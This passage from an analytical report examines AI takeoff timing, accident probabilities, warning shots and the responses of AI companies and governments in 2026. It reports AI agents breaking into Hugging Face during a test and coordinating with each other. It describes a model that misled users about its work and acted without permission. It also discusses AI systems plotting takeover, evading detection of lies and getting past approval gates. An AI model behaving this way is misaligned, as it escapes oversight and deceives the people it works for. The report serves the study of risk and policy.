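| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approval gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
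| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approval gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Even a perfect agent, with a β of 1, needs 902 time units in the physical domain and 9.4 in the digital one. Most of that gap comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one.

The simulation can't produce a date because its time units are abstract. If a digital test took an hour, the superintelligent agent would finish its physical research in about 41 days. If a digital test took a day, the agent would need 2.7 years. The ninefold limit also depends largely on an assumed β for human scientists, which nobody has measured. In the same simulation, an agent with a β of 0.009 took 55 times as long as the superintelligent one in the physical domain.

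Luuk calls the fixed duration of experiments his model's "strongest structural commitment". A superintelligence might design an experiment that tests many ideas at once, or build an instrument that replaces a slow measurement with a fast one. Luuk replies that somebody would first have to test the new method, which also takes time. This justifies a minimum delay, but not the ninefold limit. Suppose the superintelligent agent spends its first two physical tests, or 200 units, on a method that makes every later test ten times as fast. Its total time falls from 979 units to about 278. If the ordinary agent doesn't get the method, the speed-up rises from about 9 to about 31. Luuk accepts that his simulation doesn't capture this possibility.

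Running many experiments in parallel would help less, because some have to wait for the results of others. But using drug development as a guide may overstate the delay, because much of the time goes into proving that a drug is safe for patients, which isn't necessary to do harm.

The approval gates in the simulation represent safeguards such as a second person's signature. In the digital domain, they make the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the ordinary agent 1.6 times slower. Luuk concludes that gates are especially effective against intelligent systems. In absolute terms, however, they delay the superintelligent agent by 41 units and the ordinary one by 56, and the superintelligent agent still finishes far sooner. The result supports using gates, but it doesn't mean that they would delay a smarter system for longer.

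Luuk acknowledges two large exceptions to his argument. In purely digital work, experiments run at the speed of computers, so an AI could quickly learn how to break into a network or manipulate a financial system. And if a system capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, the AI doesn't have to invent one, only get past whatever controls access to it. He recommends "physics in the loop" for such systems, for example a physical key or the approval of several people.

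These exceptions cover most of what the report has described so far. Knight Capital's trading system, the CrowdStrike update and the agents at Hugging Face all did their damage through existing computers, without any new physical technology. Luuk's argument is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would invent a decisive weapon in its first week, but we can infer little from it about how soon an AI could misuse what people have already built.

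### Speed limits on deployment

Gaining access could take a long time if people are slow to give AI important work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic and social effects of AI will take decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, and the slow process of people and organisations starting to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so even explosive progress in methods needn't have sudden effects.

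Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, it had little visible effect on productivity. Factories gained from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. AI may be following a similar course. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence that a technology can be widespread but lightly used than of how much people use AI today.

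AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but self-driving cars needed over two decades of gradual road testing.

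Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it, not when they develop it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of the thesis, applies this even to AI that improves itself. If this is correct, the speed of adoption would determine when a catastrophe happens, and a takeoff model would be nearly irrelevant to predicting it.

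But an accident needs only the access that people have already granted. CrowdStrike took years to get its software onto millions of computers, and then one faulty update disabled millions of them in little more than an hour. Slow adoption slows the buildup of access, but once a system has it, each new version may inherit it overnight without anyone reconsidering whether to trust the system. Dvorsky's guess of the 2040s rested on similar reasoning about infrastructure.

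The break-in at Hugging Face is an even more direct counterexample, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any deployment. Developers who give a system internet access to test it have, in effect, already deployed it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise some exceptions themselves. They consider an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss, and they treat the escape of an agent as a separate risk. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although it could give a faulty system access to unusually dangerous equipment.

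Their argument still has some force. If a bank tests an AI system for five years before letting it move money, a failure during those years can't empty the bank's accounts. Regulators can preserve such delays, as they have in medicine and aviation. The argument is weakest for general software agents, which can use the same passwords and programs as the employees they assist, so no one has to redesign a factory to use them.

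If accidents follow adoption, they might be spread over decades, which would give people time to learn from each one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their measures of adoption and their inference that predictable effects will be gradual. Neither the number of users nor the hours of use is the right measure for accidents, because a company might use an agent for 1% of its work and still give it the administrator's password. Many companies also use the same few models, so a single fault could cause accidents at hundreds of them in one week.

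### The chance of an accident before takeoff ends

A longer takeoff leaves more time for something to go wrong. If severe accidents happen independently at an average rate of h a year, the chance of at least one in T years is:

1 − e^(−hT)

Nobody knows h for severe accidents. Minor ones are frequent, averaging about 47 a year in Manifold's ledger. Suppose severe accidents happen once every five years on average, so h is 0.2.

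| Length of takeoff | Chance of a severe accident during takeoff | Chance if takeoff is still three years away |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 10% | 50% |
| Three years | 45% | 70% |
| Ten years | 86% | 93% |

If takeoff lasts ten years, a severe accident will probably come first, as Dvorsky expected, but it probably won't if takeoff lasts half a year and begins immediately. The last column also counts the three years before takeoff, which narrows the difference considerably. If takeoff includes an intelligence explosion, T should end when the explosion begins, because an accident after that is no longer early.

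The rate would change over time. Turchin expects the yearly risk from AI to grow, unlike the risk of nuclear war, which analysts often assume is the same every year. Companies will run more agents, and those agents will be more capable and have wider permissions. If h starts at 0.2 and doubles every year, the chance of a severe accident within three years is 87%, compared with 45% if h stays constant. But people also learn, and if better safeguards halve h every year, the chance never exceeds 25%, however long takeoff lasts.

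The rate probably also depends on the speed of takeoff. Each new model brings new ways to fail, and a fast takeoff produces more new models per year. In the extreme case, the number of accidents depends only on how far AI advances, not on how long it takes. A half-year takeoff would then have six times the yearly rate of a three-year takeoff but the same 45% chance of a severe accident. People would have much less time to respond to an accident in the faster takeoff.

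Accidents may not be independent either. If they still average one every five years but come in groups of four, because several companies use the same faulty model, a group arrives only once every 20 years on average. The chance of at least one accident during a ten-year takeoff then falls from 86% to 39%, but people would have to deal with four accidents at once. A decade without accidents would also be weaker evidence of safety than the simple formula implies.

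### An illustration: from the automated coder to a catastrophe

The numbers in this illustration are invented, only to show how the parts of the estimate combine. The clock starts when a company has an automated coder. The AI then has to become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, gain access and resources, and act catastrophically, and people have to fail to contain it. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

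| Step | Time in years (range) | Total time across the range | Chance (range) | Overall chance across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the level that suffices | 2 (0–10) | 1.5–11.5 years | 80% (50–100%) | 2.5–5% |
| It gains access and resources | 1 (0–3) | 2.5–5.5 years | 50% (20–90%) | 1.6–7.2% |
| It acts in a catastrophic way | 0.5 (0–2) | 3–5 years | 20% (2–80%) | 0.4–16% |
| People fail to contain it | Included in the time to act | Unchanged | 50% (20–90%) | 1.6–7.2% |

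With the central values, a catastrophe would come 3.5 years after the automated coder, but it would have only a 4% chance of happening:

2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 years

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4%

The time to reach the required capability moves the date most, by ten years. It depends on both takeoff speed and the level of capability a catastrophe requires, and the level can matter more than the speed. If an automated coder is already capable enough, this time is zero. If a catastrophe requires superintelligence, even a rapid takeoff adds a year or so. Amodei's forecast of a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months is so short partly because the swarm requires only better agents, not superintelligence.

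For an accident, the other delays may also disappear. If a company has already given its agents control of essential systems, they don't need the year for gaining access, and a fault can take effect in minutes. The central estimate then falls from 3.5 years to two, all of which is the wait for AI to become capable enough. If today's AI is already capable enough, an accident could happen before the automated coder arrives.

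The overall chance depends most on whether the AI would act catastrophically, which moves it from 0.4% to 16%. A more precise takeoff model would hardly narrow that range. *AI 2027* had a takeoff model but nothing comparable for forecasting what its AI would want. Lifland told AXRP that this was probably one of the hardest parts to predict. He and his colleagues listed possible goals and chose one that seemed plausible, and he recalled giving it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

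## Whether a contained accident would prevent a worse one

Dvorsky expected the first AI disaster to do some good, because it would probably be a call to action before something worse happened. AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for a harmful event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that makes decision-makers take AI risk much more seriously. But even if an accident alarmed every government in the world, a worse one could still follow, because taking a risk seriously doesn't by itself reduce it.

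### What a warning shot needs in order to work

Five conditions have to hold:

1. The accident happens before the catastrophe it warns of.
2. People notice it.
3. They recognise that AI caused it.
4. They treat it as evidence about more capable systems, and not only about the one that failed.
5. They still have time to act, and they use it.

The cause of an accident could be hard to recognise. If somebody used AI to design a virus that started a pandemic, the virus might carry no trace of AI's help. Scientists still disagree about where the virus behind COVID-19 came from. A break-in by AI agents is easier to attribute, because the developer has records of what its agents did.

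If each condition had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, a warning would work about 33% of the time. Three independent accidents would raise the chance that at least one worked to about 70%. Real accidents wouldn't be independent, though, because people get used to bad news and are less shocked by the third break-in by an AI agent than by the first.

A warning can also prompt the wrong action. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 alarmed Americans, and their government sped up its own space programme. A government that saw a rival's AI agents black out a city might likewise conclude that it needed better agents.

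### Why the first failures may be clumsy

The optimistic argument is that less capable or badly planned systems will fail first, where people can see them. Suppose a hundred AI systems secretly plan to seize power, and each must guess how long to prepare. They need eight months, and their guesses average eight months with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident system will then act after about three months on average, long before it is ready, and its failure will expose the danger from the other 99. With only three such systems, the earliest would act after about 6.3 months on average and be much better prepared.

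This model assumes that the systems make independent mistakes. A hundred copies of one AI model might all make nearly the same guess, and might also coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. A cautious system could wait until it was almost certain to win.

The argument is stronger for accidents, which don't require a plot. A company only has to give an unreliable system too much access, and companies will use many mediocre systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly expects people to see and correct misbehaviour in weaker systems, because these are easier to stop and worse at predicting what will get them caught. He calls this misbehaviour a "warning shot" even when it does no harm. His examples include breaking out of a contained environment and getting unauthorised access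 to resources, and the agents at Hugging Face did both.

### Why people may draw the wrong lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Will there be warning shots?* explains why they wouldn't wait for a disaster to change people's minds. They think a superintelligence that turned against people would leave no survivors to learn from it. Any disaster that people survive will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and its lessons may not apply to superintelligence.

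They imagine a terrorist who gets past an AI's safeguards and uses it to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. They could also claim that the safeguards failed because the AI was too stupid to recognise the trick, and that a smarter one is needed. Either response would turn the disaster into a reason to build more capable AI sooner.

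Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the warnings will ever be unambiguous. They recall that around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people reacted little. There was always a reason to dismiss the result, such as an artificial test or a low success rate. By the time an AI makes an attempt competent enough to be frightening, the public may be used to hearing about them.

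Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Experts hadn't ruled out that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, and the two argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest research, which makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 that research was continuing largely unhindered around the world. Nobody has proved a leak, so the comparison best fits an AI accident whose cause is also uncertain. A disaster that investigators clearly traced to AI might get a stronger response.

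Engineers also have to be able to learn from the accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA identified the probable causes and changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contend that AI developers can't do the same, because nobody understands in detail why a model behaves as it does. Developers instead retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Their argument is a good objection to claims that a developer has fixed a model, but it matters less for containment. OpenAI could learn that somebody should have acted on the alerts of June 2026 without understanding its agents' reasoning.

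### How much time a warning leaves

Carlsmith prefers warnings that come early, when systems are easier to control and people have longer to work out what the warnings mean. If highly capable systems follow soon after the first serious warnings, researchers and governments have little time to change course. He accepts that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product.

The time between a contained accident and the arrival of more dangerous capabilities is probably shrinking. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the pace, a warning that would have come a year before some dangerous capability would come only six months before it.

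Carlsmith doesn't think slow progress would be enough either. People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what gets them caught, so visible misbehaviour could become rarer while the underlying problem stays the same. Some companies or governments may also continue even when everyone knows there is a danger, because they think it is smaller than others do or because they want the profit.

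He compares this with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began paying attention in the late 1960s, and scientists were approaching a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem is still unsolved. He notes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to attribute, which would help, but climate policy had decades to fail and try again.

### What the companies did after July 2026

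OpenAI made the changes most directly connected with the break-in at Hugging Face. It introduced a monitoring system to catch misbehaving agents quickly and required its engineers to use stricter safeguards in tests, as InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Detection took up most of the response time in July, so better monitoring addresses the right weakness. No outsider has yet published evidence that OpenAI now notices problems sooner.

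In August the company also halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) attributes the halt to safety risks the company had found in its next model, Astra. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company says this pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

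OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model misled users about what it had done more often than its predecessor, started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. According to InfoCity, OpenAI still expects to train new models from the same base after studying what caused these problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies neglect this kind of investigation. If the study finds no causes and OpenAI just trains until the test results improve, Carlsmith's worry about hidden misbehaviour applies.

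Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the delay within a wider push to slow down. As part of that push, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. As quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", not to impose an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes how many people became far more alarmed after the letter, as details of the Hugging Face break-in emerged. Those details gave the letter more force.

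On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* prompted the endorsements. He forecast a more capable swarm, treating a minor accident as evidence about stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected people to miss that inference.

Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects continue during the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic had also begun training sensitive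 models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it decides when its safety work is good enough. The article also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and that it released new models in September and November. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but it slowed one future model while the existing products kept improving.

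### What the companies only proposed

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

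The proposal would use perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as one measure of progress. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist considers the score hard to compare between companies. The score also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, so no company could be found in breach.

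In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He instead wants a law that requires testing and limits how fast AI can build its own successor. Diario TI reports that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to require. A company that waits alone may lose ground to its rivals, which is a reason to want a law, but 14 days is also a modest sacrifice for a company that considers the danger urgent.

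Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei offers no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. If that claim is wrong, more time and better monitoring may not be enough.

### What governments did

Donald Trump and the technology executives Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg did not accept the call for a slowdown, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). White found policymakers elsewhere divided over how to balance safety and innovation in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. A pact between AI companies alone could also create antitrust risks, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises them on limiting those risks.

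The White House encouraged some precautions through its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei sees the accord as support for steps like his plan for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He also welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could shorten the week or more that governments might otherwise spend finding out who caused an accident. Neither measure requires a company to slow down.

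Proposals went further in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report commissioned by California's governor, which recommends giving the state power to cap AI's self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Members of Congress outlined a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act. As of 20 November, none of these proposals was law.

California's next governor plans to start work on the recommendations in January 2027. Amodei forecasts that a swarm capable of taking over the internet could appear as early as March. If that date is right, the state will have about two months to pass a law and bring it into force. Hashim and colleagues also quote the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year at the current rate. Companies can suspend a test in a day, but on these forecasts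 even an unusually fast law could come too late.

### Which changes came from the incidents

Some of the caution began before July. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June, according to an October post by Amodei that Tech Trenches cites. In June, Amodei was already treating the cybersecurity risks of Mythos Preview as undeniable evidence of AI's dangers. That month he proposed mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a release, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). So the similar proposal in his November essay can't be credited to the break-ins.

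Hashim and colleagues attribute the alarm in November to a different source, the report that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's own research. That finding moved legislators without anyone being harmed, so measurement can sometimes have the same effect as a warning shot.

| Response | What had happened by early December 2026 | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's suspension of cybersecurity tests | Done in July | Direct |
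| OpenAI's new monitoring and stricter test safeguards | Introduced | Direct |
| OpenAI's pledge to invest more in safety | Promised | Direct |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Carried out | Partial, since risks in new models also played a part |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled, development of its base continues | Indirect, since the model failed its own tests |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Work begun | Indirect, through Amodei's September essay |
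| Anthropic's six-week delay | Announced and apparently under way | Amodei denies that any specific incident caused it |
| White House accord | Agreed, but voluntary | Plausible, but hard to separate from other pressure |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Proposed | Weak |
| Californian and federal laws | Proposed | Weak, since the report on Anthropic's research was the main trigger |

The incidents clearly changed how two companies test their models, and they probably made a slowdown easier to discuss. Most of the definite changes are ones a company could make and reverse on its own. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that some people will push ahead after a warning. It fits less well with the prediction that people would collectively do little, because companies gave up time and at least one product.

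The July break-ins were also a weak test of Dvorsky's claim, because they did little harm and he was writing about a disaster. The forecaster Nate Silver, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, predicts with medium confidence that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would very rapidly change which policies seem politically possible. The response would depend on which proposals were ready. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, partly because some officials already wanted to. A draft law on emergency shutdowns could therefore be useful after an accident, even if it has no chance of passing before one.

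A well-contained accident is less likely to prevent a worse one, because it frightens fewer people. If a company stops an agent within a minute, the public may never hear of it, and the company may conclude that its defences are adequate. An accident that was only just contained would be a far more persuasive warning, but nobody could safely plan on one. Developers could instead publish near-misses in enough detail for others to see what a more capable agent could have done with the same access.
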